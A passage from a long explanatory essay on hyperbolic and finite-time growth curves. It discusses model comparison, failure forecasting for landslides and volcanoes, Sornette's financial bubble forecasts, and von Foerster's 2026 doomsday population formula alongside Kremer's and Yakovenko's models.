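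The growth rates within each half show the difference more clearly. On the hyperbola, growth would rise from 1.1% to 1.8% a year in the first half and to 5.3% in the second, while the actual rates stay at 1% and 3%. A comparison should therefore include a curve with a break. If possible, the analyst should have an independent reason for the break's date, such as a new technology or policy, because a series of straight lines with enough freely chosen breaks can approximate any curve.

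Nielsen (2017) complains that people make the opposite mistake and see a change of trend in a single hyperbola. Hyperbolic growth is slow for a long time and then very fast, so it looks to them like stagnation followed by a take-off, even if the same process operated throughout. Both mistakes are possible in the dispute over premodern economic growth because the data are sparse.

### Adding up exponentials

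As in a tumour where one cell type takes over, growth can accelerate even if nothing that contributes to it does. Let 99 units grow at 1% a year and one unit at 10%, both compounded continuously. The total is

99e^(0.01t) + e^(0.1t)

| Year | Total | Share of the fast part | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 139 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 312 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 75 | 2,018 | 90% | 9.1% |
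| 100 | 22,296 | 99% | 9.9% |

In general, the growth rate of such a total rises at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares.

Someone whose data end in year 50 could easily predict a singularity by mistake. By then the total has tripled and its growth rate is nearly five times as high. On a plot of log growth rate against log size, the line between the first and last points has a slope of about 1.4, so r appears to be 2.4. The formula for the time left then predicts a singularity about 14 years later, in year 64. But the total that year is only about 790, and its growth never exceeds 10% a year.

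A constant background in a measurement also makes exponential growth look super-exponential until the background becomes negligible.

The resemblance between a hyperbola and a sum of exponentials goes deeper than this example. For any time before t*,

1/(t* - t) = ∫ e^(-st*) e^(st) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

The right-hand side sums exponentials with every possible growth rate s, and the faster ones start out smaller. A simple hyperbola is therefore exactly a sum of infinitely many exponentials, with no fastest one. A plot of the total alone can't show whether there is a fastest part that will eventually cap the total's growth rate, so it helps to measure the parts separately.

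### Comparing the candidates fairly

A fair comparison needs an explicit noise model, which describes how the data are likely to differ from the curve. A measurement error usually affects one observation, but a war or an epidemic can change the level from which all later growth starts. If an analyst treats such lasting shocks as separate errors in each observation, the results will look much more certain than they are.

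With the noise model, we can calculate the likelihood of each curve, which is how probable the observed data would be if that curve were correct. Suppose the worked example is the true curve and we have 20 evenly spaced measurements with independent errors of about 5%. If the measurements cover only the first doubling, they will typically favour the hyperbola over the best-fitting exponential by only about 4 to 1. Measurements covering three doublings will usually be enough to tell the two curves apart, even with errors of around 20%.

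More flexible curves fit better simply because they have more parameters to adjust. Two common measures correct for this, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2p - 2 ln L

BIC = p ln n - 2 ln L

Here p is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of observations and L the highest likelihood the curve can reach. Lower values are better. An exponential and a simple hyperbola each have two parameters besides the noise, so they get the same penalty. A logistic curve and a hyperbola with a free r each have three, and an exponential with one break has four. An extra parameter improves the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. For BIC, the threshold is 1.5 with 20 observations and 2.3 with 100.

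These measures still depend on how well a curve fits past data. In a 1998 study cited by Sandberg and colleagues, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known growth curves and found that measures of fit alone were a poor guide to which curve had produced the data.

For a hyperbola, the analyst should also report a range for t*. One way to find it is a likelihood profile. The analyst fixes t* at one date, fits the other parameters, records the likelihood and repeats this for many dates. According to *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023), the data determine a parameter well if its profile has a narrow peak, but not if the profile is wide and flat. If the profile of a hyperbola with a free r stays high as t* moves ever further into the future, the data haven't ruled out exponential growth.

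Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, fitted a model to the 180 days before the Shanghai stock index peaked on 12 June 2015. The model combines accelerating growth with oscillations that become faster towards a critical time. The best estimate of the critical time was in early July, but 18 June had a likelihood 64% as high. That difference is too small to choose between the two dates, so reporting only the best one would have hidden the other. They also note that an ordinary likelihood profile can be too narrow, because it treats the other parameters as if their values were known, and they use a modified version that corrects for this.

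Analysts can also test the result on simulated data. They use the rival model, such as an exponential with a break, to generate many artificial records with the same length, gaps and noise as the real one. They then fit all the candidate curves to each record and count how often a hyperbola fits best by at least as wide a margin as it does on the real data, even though the rival model produced the data. If that happens often, the real result is weak evidence for a hyperbola. Kar and colleagues recommend testing methods this way on as broad a range of models as possible, since the analyst may not know which rival is realistic.

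Curves that are almost identical within the data often diverge soon afterwards, so an out-of-sample test can reveal more than a comparison of fits. The exponential that stays within 3% of the worked example until year 50 is 11% too low in year 60 and 31% too low in year 75. In an expanding-window test, the analyst fits each curve to the early data, forecasts what comes next, adds another observation and repeats. Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a hyperbola, in this way and chose its main forecasting horizon in advance.

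The forecasts from successive windows overlap, so ten consecutive successes may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. If growth changed only once during the record, the result may also depend heavily on whether the forecasts start before or after the change. A hyperbola's fitted t* can fall within the test period, in which case the forecast becomes infinite at that date and doesn't exist after it. These cases should count as failures, because leaving them out would remove the hyperbola's worst errors.

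## How have real-time forecasts from finite-time curves done?

The strictest out-of-sample test of a finite-time curve is to publish the date it predicts before that date arrives. Geologists have done this for slope collapses and volcanic eruptions, and a group around the physicist Didier Sornette at ETH Zurich has done it for the ends of financial bubbles.

### The inverse-rate method

Rock under a steady load can creep for months before it breaks. Each new crack shifts some of the load onto the rock that is still intact, which then cracks faster. In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a relation between the speed v of such a process and its acceleration. It is the growth equation with a speed in place of a size:

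dv/dt = kv^r

Here v can be the speed of a moving slope or the number of small earthquakes a day under a volcano. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) say in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* that r is usually between 1 and 2 and often close to 2.

With r = 2, the speed follows a simple hyperbola, so 1/v falls by the same amount every day:

1/v = k(t* - t)

To make a forecast, plot 1/v against time, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to zero, where the speed would be infinite. For example, take a slope with these speeds:

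| Day | Speed (mm per day) | 1/speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

The last column falls by 0.01 a day and will reach zero in another 20 days, so the forecast is that the slope will collapse on day 50, ending the pattern. If the pattern lasts until day 49, the speed will have doubled 5.6 times, from 2 to 100 mm a day, but the slope will have moved only about 39 cm.

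The straight line works only if r is 2. With r = 1.5, 1/v falls more and more slowly, so a line drawn at its current slope reaches zero in half the remaining time. With r above 2, the line reaches zero too late.

### How accurate is it?

Bell and colleagues tested the method on simulated records in which failure came on day 1,000. During the last third of the period, the forecast date was too early in all 200 of their simulations of a deforming material.

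The usual way of fitting the line helps to explain this. Suppose the true speed is 2 mm a day, so its reciprocal is 0.5, and the measurement is off by 1 mm a day. A reading of 1 gives a reciprocal of 1, while a reading of 3 gives 0.33. The first error is three times as large as the second, so on average noise pushes the reciprocals up. The effect is strongest early in the record, when speeds are low, so the line becomes too steep and reaches zero too soon.

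Bell and colleagues instead fitted the curve to the speeds themselves, using an error model suited to the data, such as a Poisson distribution for earthquake counts. They made forecasts on days 750, 850 and 950, by which time the speed had doubled 1.6, 2.2 and 3.5 times. The average error was close to zero, and the forecasts varied much less.

The new method also did better in two laboratory experiments on sandstone. For the 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, both methods gave dates that were too early. The old method routinely gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made, so the error was obvious.

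None of these were real-time forecasts. For at least one of the sandstone experiments, Bell and colleagues took the exponent from an analysis of the whole record, including the data from after each forecast, which a forecaster in the field wouldn't have had.

Real volcanoes are also less regular than simulations. Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015) found in *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method* that forecasts usually work better if a single phase of accelerating earthquakes precedes the eruption. *Using volcanic tremor for eruption forecasting at White Island volcano, New Zealand* describes an automatic algorithm that issues forecasts whenever tremor increases. But the researchers tuned it to the unrest between August 2011 and January 2014, so its performance in those months isn't an independent test.

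### Bursts and pauses

Landslides often speed up in bursts, with quiet phases in between. A burst can look like the final acceleration and cause a false alarm. Lei and Sornette (2025), in *Log‐Periodic Power Law Singularities in Landslide Dynamics*, observe that the quiet phases typically get shorter and propose a curve that includes them:

Ω = a + (t* - t)^m × [b + c cos(ω ln(t* - t) - φ)]

Ω is the total so far, such as the distance the slope has moved. When m is between 0 and 1, the total stays finite at t*, but the speed becomes infinite. The cosine adds bursts, and the intervals between them shrink by a fixed factor. With ω = 10, each interval is 53% as long as the one before, so if one burst comes 100 days before t*, the next three come 53, 28 and 15 days before it.

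The spacing of the bursts therefore helps to estimate the date. Two successive intervals of 47 and 25 days imply that all the later ones will total about 28 days. But the curve has seven adjustable parameters, so it can also fit some patterns that are only noise.

Lei and Sornette have tested the model on 52 landslide crises in that paper and on 49 landslides in *A physics-based generalised failure law for forecasting catastrophic landslides* (2025). Their largest collection has 109 events, including landslides, glacier collapses and volcanic eruptions. All these tests are retrospective. Testing the model on slopes that failed also can't show how often it would have predicted failure for slopes that remained stable.

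A real-time test is under way at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off the Oregon coast that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Lei, Sornette and colleagues describe the test in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025). They seal each forecast and publish only its digital fingerprint, a code that would change if anyone altered the document. They have sealed twelve forecasts since November 2025, roughly one a month, and will open them after the next eruption.

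That makes it impossible to hide failures, but the researchers will decide what counts as a success only after they open the forecasts, and they may adjust the model in the meantime. With twelve forecasts of a single eruption, some could also come close by luck.

Researchers successfully forecast Axial's 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, to within a one-year window, using the way the seafloor had swelled before rather than a finite-time curve. Later forecasts with the same method failed because the volcano no longer swelled at a steady rate.

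### A model of financial bubbles

The log-periodic model came to finance from engineering. *Predictability of catastrophic events* describes how researchers found the shrinking oscillations in the sounds of Ariane rocket pressure tanks nearing rupture. They then looked for the same pattern in other systems.

*Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) derives the curve for markets from two assumptions. First, investors want compensation for the risk of a crash. If a crash would cut the price by 30% and has a 1% chance of happening each day, the price has to rise by 0.3% a day on average to make the asset worth holding. Second, traders imitate one another, which makes a crash more and more likely as t* approaches, so the price has to rise faster and faster. The result is the landslide formula with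 the logarithm of the price in place of Ω.

In this model, t* is the most likely time for the bubble to end. The total probability of a crash before then stays below 1, so holding the asset can be rational. The bubble may also end without a crash, with prices rising more slowly.

The signal in prices is weak. With m = 0.7, a value Sornette and colleagues use in a test, and ignoring the oscillations, the price's growth rate rises by only 62% as the time left shrinks from 300 days to 60. A slope with r = 2 would speed up fivefold over the same period.

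### The sealed forecasts of bubbles

Sornette's group says that it announced the end of several bubbles in advance, including those in oil in 2008 and Chinese shares in 2009. Individual announcements are hard to assess without a list of those that failed. The group therefore started a series of sealed forecasts, which Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) describe in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. For each asset, they gave a window that had a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and a wider one with a 90% chance. These were the first four:

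| Asset | 60% window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Stopped rising in the window, fell 11% later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | Fell 13% over 68 days, starting in the window |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | Fell 12% over 32 days, then recovered |

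The group counted Brazil and gold as successes, said the bond forecast came too late and called cotton a partial success or failure. But the 11% fall in Brazil came about two weeks after even the wider window had closed, so Brazil is a success only if a levelling-off counts as one. The group hadn't defined success in advance. It also didn't report how often prices level off or fall by similar amounts in randomly chosen windows, so we can't tell whether the forecasts did better than chance.

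Gold is a doubtful success for another reason. The group reported on 3 May 2010 that gold had left its bubble. But a second set of forecasts, in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Volume II (2010), lists gold as a bubble again as of 12 May, this time priced in Swiss francs.

The third set of forecasts was larger, with windows for 25 assets. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) published it in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Volume III, using data up to 10 November 2010. They later scored each forecast from -1 to 1 and called the scores "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 forecasts got the top score and at least three got the lowest.

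Those 15 successes are far from independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, including at least 13 of the 15 with the top score. 23 of the 90% windows had opened by 10 November, so nearly all of them included the same broad market fall. The result is closer to one successful forecast than to 15, with a lead time of a few days at most.

### Is the critical time stable?

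Several critics have argued that prices barely determine the date t*. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) show that changing t* a lot, together with the timing of the oscillations, can leave the fit almost as good. Adding or removing a single data point can therefore move t* substantially.

The error was measured on 1,000 artificial price records, generated from the model itself with noise like that before the 1987 crash in Hong Kong. Averaged over all the records, the estimate of t* was accurate from about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one record, and the standard deviation of estimates from single records was about half of the time left. With 60 days to go, the 95% range ran from the current day to 120 days ahead. Forecasts from real prices are likely to be less accurate, since real prices needn't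 follow the model.

Sornette and colleagues replied in 2011 that fitting many curves over different periods solves much of the problem. They simulated 240 days of data with a true t* on day 300. Their estimates averaged day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days, a third of the 60 days left. However, they describe only the distribution of their noise and don't mention any carry-over from one day to the next. Brée and colleagues used noise in which most of each day's deviation carries over. Sornette and colleagues accept that the errors around real fits carry over in this way, so Brée and colleagues' less favourable test is probably more realistic.

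In an earlier dispute over lead time, the economist James Feigenbaum found that the oscillations were no longer statistically significant without the last year of data. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* replies that a forecast so far ahead isn't warranted, and that the group's predictions used data ending within a few months of t*. It also concedes that earlier papers hadn't stated a precise method for making predictions.

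The rules for accepting a fit have also changed. Anders Johansen, who helped develop the model, objected when former colleagues dropped the requirement that m be below 1. They replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that a condition on ω is much more effective for detecting bubbles. Even if they are right, each new version of the rules needs its own record of forecasts.

One study identified five bubbles in the American S&P 500 share index between 1950 and 2008 and claimed that all of them preceded well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and counted 12 crashes, only two of which followed any of the five bubbles. By that definition, the model missed ten crashes and gave three false alarms.

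Sornette and colleagues argue that the model applies only to crashes that grow out of a bubble. Of 49 exceptionally large falls in various markets, they attribute 25 to bubbles and 22 to outside events that nobody could have predicted from prices. Even if they are right, the model could predict only about half of such falls.

### The forecast for 2052

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette applied the same curves to human history. They estimated a critical time of 2052, plus or minus 10 years, for both world population and the economy, compared with 2026 for von Foerster's group.

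The range of 10 years is much too narrow because it reflects small changes to the data and leaves out most of the uncertainty about which curve to use. A finite-time curve without oscillations put the population singularity in 2078. With oscillations, the best fit gave 2056 and the second-best gave 2079. Johansen and Sornette then refitted the curve to eight versions of the population data, with a few points added or removed at either end. The range comes from the seven versions that gave similar dates. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a significantly different result.

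The economic evidence adds less than it seems to. For world output, the critical time was set by hand to 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the curve fitted satisfactorily each time, so those fits don't pick out a date. For the Dow Jones share index, the simpler curve gave a critical time of 2068. A more complicated one gave 2053, after most of the fits were discarded because their parameters fell outside the ranges considered reasonable.

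The Dow fit also forecast that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018-2020 and 100,000 in 2026, although Johansen and Sornette warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. From there, it would have had to rise by a factor of 2.5 in about two and a half years to reach 100,000 in 2026.

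The population growth rate was already falling when they published. They put its peak at 2.1% a year in 1970, about 80 years before the critical time. Because 80 years is only 4% of the 2,000-year record, they interpreted the slowdown as the start of the transition. But if a rising growth rate and a falling one both count as signs of an approaching transition, population data can hardly contradict the forecast.

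### When is a forecast date useful?

Knowing the mechanism helps these forecasts most. Laboratory experiments can test whether cracking in rock accelerates according to Voight's relation. Herding among traders is a plausible mechanism for bubbles, but its extent can't be measured from prices, and news can end a bubble at any time.

It also helps if the event is unmistakable, like the collapse of a slope. The end of a bubble is harder to identify because it can be anything from a crash to slower growth.

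Dense data make it easier to separate the trend from noise. The instruments at Axial measure pressure every second, while estimates of world population before modern times are sparse and come partly from statistical models. Forecasters can also use past cases to estimate how large the errors usually are and in which direction they go. Geologists have records of over a hundred failures, but there is only one world economy, and it has never passed through a singularity.

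Finally, forecasters can update a predicted date as it approaches. If the standard deviation stays at half of the time left, as in the simulations by Brée and colleagues, it falls from 30 days when 60 remain to five days when ten remain. Ten days may still be enough time to close a road or evacuate a village. For a critical time 50 years away, the same ratio would give a standard deviation of 25 years.

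## Did world population grow hyperbolically?

The best-known forecast from a curve that reaches infinity in finite time comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to the UN estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. But the formula was roughly right for three decades after publication, and it also fits the two and a half centuries before it.

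### The doomsday formula

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, like fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. They can form coalitions, so a large population may cope with nature better than a small one. The percentage growth rate would then rise with the number of people, N:

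growth rate = aN^(1/k)

The feedback exponent r is 1 + 1/k, and the solution is

N = K / (t* - t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The best fit had these constants:

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical error was about 7%. A k of 0.990 means an r of 2.01, almost exactly the simple hyperbola. (The paper also gives a as 5.5 × 10^-12, although its own equations imply about 4.3 × 10^-12. The forecast doesn't depend on this.)

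The precise day, 13 November, was a joke; it was von Foerster's birthday. The figure 2026.87 is rounded to two decimals, so it could be any date from 12 to 16 November, and its stated error is five and a half years either way.

The whole record up to 1958 contained about four doublings of the population, and the formula required more than three further doublings by 2020, with infinitely many to follow. The extrapolation looked short to von Foerster and colleagues because they measured it in years, and it went only 4% beyond their last observation.

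### How the formula compares with the record

The recorded figures in this table up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and those after 1990 come from later counts and estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
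| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

From 1700 to 1990, the formula stays within about 11% of recorded population. In the first years after publication, its predictions were too low. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, the historian Alan MacEachern says that population fell behind the formula around 1993, and that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s.

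Population growth fell behind the formula before total population did. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula required 1.6%. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year and the formula required 2.4%. The total was still ahead of the formula in 1990 only because population had grown so fast in the 1950s and 1960s. For about 30 years after the growth rate peaked, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was on course.

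Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper doesn't show the calculations, and Kremer's population estimates don't support the claim. On a plot of 1/N against time, a straight line through his estimates for the years 1 and 800 reaches zero around the year 3500. If the second estimate is instead for 1600 or 1800, the line reaches zero around 2325 or 2220. The estimates that von Foerster and colleagues used may have given better results, but then the claim depends heavily on the choice of estimates.

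### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that growth rises with population and gave only a loose reason for it. The economist Kremer derived the same equation from a chain of cause and effect.

The chain starts with ideas. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people come up with twice as many inventions. An invention costs no more to make if more people use it, and it can eventually spread to everyone. If T is the level of technology and P is population, then

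growth rate of T = bP

where b measures how inventive each person is.

Better technology raises output, which in a farming society mostly means food. But the amount of land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the one before:

output = T × P^α, with α below 1

Output per person is therefore T/P^(1-α). Kremer's value for α is about 2/3, so if population doubles while technology stays the same, output per person falls by 21%.

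Finally, food turns into people. If income rises above a certain level, population grows until there are so many people that income is back where it started. If income falls below that level, population shrinks. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe this as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory: better technology eventually leads to more people, who are not much richer than before. For income to stay constant, P has to rise as T^(1/(1-α)), or T cubed when α is 2/3. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people, and

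growth rate of P = 3bP

This is the simple hyperbola, with r = 2.

The value of r depends on how ideas build on one another. Kremer considers an alternative in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to P^(2/3), so r is 5/3. The curve still has a singularity as long as more output keeps producing more people, so inventions don't have to improve technology by a fixed percentage to produce one.

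### Growth against population

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people raised the growth rate by 0.52 percentage points a year. The fitted line gives almost exactly zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Its slope and the 1990 population of 5.3 billion imply a singularity in late 2025, about a year from von Foerster's date.

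When Kremer let the exponent vary, r came out between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on the period and how he weighted the data. He warns that the data barely distinguish between such values.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because a regression on growth rates hardly notices the distant past. If growth was 0.04% a year and the line predicts 0.01%, the line is wrong by a factor of four, but the error of 0.03 points is tiny beside the 2% of the 1960s. A tougher check is to calculate how long population should have taken to grow from one size to another at Kremer's slope:

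| Growth in population | Time at Kremer's slope | Time in Kremer's data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million to 170 million (10,000 BC to AD 1) | about 47,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 170 million to 545 million (1 to 1600) | about 770 years | 1,600 years |
| 610 million to 3.0 billion (1700 to 1960) | about 250 years | 260 years |

The agreement in the last row is remarkably close. But before the year 1, population grew nearly five times as fast as the hyperbolic law predicts, and for the next 1,600 years it grew half as fast as predicted.

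Kremer's broader claim holds up better. Average population growth was below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Growth accelerated long before the Industrial Revolution, though not along a single hyperbola. However, ancient population figures are unreliable, which is one of Ben Garfinkel's criticisms of Kremer that the next section discusses.

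### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares regions that were cut off from one another, so it doesn't depend on a long series of estimates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more people and so more inventors. By 1500 the larger regions should have had better technology and denser populations.

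| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | not given |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by initial population. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania came fourth, lacking even the boomerang and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four regions that were still inhabited ending up in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

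Those odds assume that nothing else favoured the larger regions, but a larger landmass tends to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The model fits the population densities less well than the ranking. Its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density, and Kremer needed a slope more than six times as steep as the one in his regression to match the Old World.

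Tasmania does support a link between population and technology, but not quite the one in the model, because it suggests that small populations can lose skills as well as invent slowly. Tasmanians had once made bone tools but lost the ability. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich of how this could happen, in which the island's population of only about 4,000 was too small to pass on complex skills reliably.

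### A hyperbola since about 1700

The change of pace in Kremer's data also appears in a newer series. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to population from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that a single hyperbola doesn't fit the whole period.

Until about 3000 BC, growth was close to exponential, with a doubling time of around 1,900 years. After that it accelerated slowly. Yakovenko describes both stages with the logistic equation with a plus in place of its minus sign, so that growth starts out nearly exponential and becomes hyperbolic:

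dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Here T is a length of time, not technology, and C is a constant. With the values that fit the data before 1700, the singularity would arrive only in 3130, and the world would have about 0.8 billion people today.

Around 1693 the fit switches to a second curve. It has the same form, but the coefficient on N² is about four times as large, and the singularity moves to 2030. At the crossover, the growth rate rises from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. Kremer's figures show a similar change, with growth averaging 0.09% a year between 1200 and 1650 and 0.33% between 1700 and 1750. The earlier period includes the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the fall of the Ming dynasty.

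Yakovenko's curves have a total of seven adjustable constants, and he judges the fit by eye instead of comparing it statistically with rival curves. His exact date for the change is therefore not very reliable. The evidence that a change happened is stronger, because von Foerster's formula and Kremer's slope also fail to match the data before about 1700.

Yakovenko attributes the faster growth to fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This could just mean that more people burned more fuel, so it doesn't show that fuel caused the population growth.

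### A peak in 2030?

After 2000, the reciprocal of population stopped falling in a straight line. To follow the bend, Yakovenko rounds off the singularity with a formula that physicists use for curves that approach each other without crossing:

1/N = √(1/H² + 1/M²)

H is the hyperbolic curve and M is the maximum population. While H is far below M, population follows H. When H becomes infinite, population peaks at M. In the best fit, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

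The UN instead projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) still cited that figure two weeks before the doomsday date.

Some forecasters think the UN's population forecast is too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion in 2056 if current trends continue, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*. The UN's own low-birth scenario, cited in Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), has a peak of 8.9 billion in 2053. Even these forecasts put the peak more than 20 years later than Yakovenko does.

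The UN's figure of 8.3 billion already exceeds his predicted maximum of 8.23 billion, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. He also predicts an extreme decline, to 5.8 billion in 32 years. The world's population would have to shrink by about 1.1% a year, while in Japan deaths currently exceed births by only 0.77% of the population.

Yakovenko regards a delay of a decade or two as minor on the scale of human history. But the steep decline comes from the rounding formula, which makes the fall after the peak mirror the rise before it. His reason for the turn doesn't require a decline. He argues that society can't keep changing on timescales shorter than a human lifetime, which limits the growth rate. As in the worked example at the start, such a limit would turn the hyperbola into an exponential, with population still rising.

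### The demographic transition

A fall in births broke the pattern. The demographic transition is the shift from many births and deaths to few of both. Deaths fall first. Medicine, hygiene and better food keep more children alive, and population grows quickly because parents still have as many children as before. Later, parents have fewer children as child deaths become rare, people move to cities and contraception spreads. Growth then slows and may reverse.

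The first stage could never have sustained a hyperbola for long. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev points out in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that growth can't keep accelerating this way once most children survive. Biology also limits births. Von Foerster's formula required the population to grow by 14% a year in 2020. If a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, each of them would have needed a baby about every 21 months, even if nobody died. A year before the critical time, each would have needed about four babies a year.

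Fertility fell long before population came near that limit. The average number of children per woman dropped from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX. Population is still growing mainly because the large generations born earlier are having children.

Kremer's full model includes this turn. Population can't adjust instantly to better technology, so as inventions come faster, it falls behind and income per person rises. At low incomes, higher income speeds up population growth. Above a certain level, it slows population growth, because higher wages make parents' time more expensive and families invest more in education. The acceleration that makes growth hyperbolic therefore ends the pattern by raising incomes past that level. Kremer published in 1993, when growth had already been slowing for two decades, so his model explains the slowdown after the fact.

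After the demographic transition, more people can still produce more ideas, and ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more people. Alexander (2019) dates this break to around 1960 and suggests that AI could restore the loop, because money could pay for AI systems that do research.

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one option. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Ediev attributes the fall to people almost everywhere now wanting about two children.

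### Law or description?

The hyperbola's constants change from one era to the next, which they shouldn't if it were a law. Kremer's data imply an exponent r of about 1.3 between the period from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and the period from AD 1 to 1600, because population was about 12 times as large in the later period but its growth rate only doubled. Between the early 18th century and the 1960s, population rose fivefold and its growth rate sixfold, so r was about 2.1. The economist Javier Birchenall makes a similar criticism in a *Science* article, according to a summary in the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*. He thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster mistook a temporary change in population for a universal law.

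The hyperbola describes world population well for about three centuries. Ediev considers the fit exceptionally good from 1600 to the middle of the 20th century, a period that starts somewhat earlier than Yakovenko's. Population doubled about 2.3 times from 1700 until its growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and 3.3 times from 1700 to 2000, when it was still within about 13% of the formula's value.

A sixfold rise in the growth rate rules out a single exponential, but it could have happened without feedback between population and ideas. Death rates fell in some countries generations before others, so world growth could have accelerated as more countries entered the first stage of the demographic transition, even though each did so only once. Ediev thinks the feedback may still have been real, with larger populations producing the knowledge that kept more people alive. We can't tell from world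 totals alone how much of the acceleration came from each.

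## Did world output accelerate continuously or in a few jumps?

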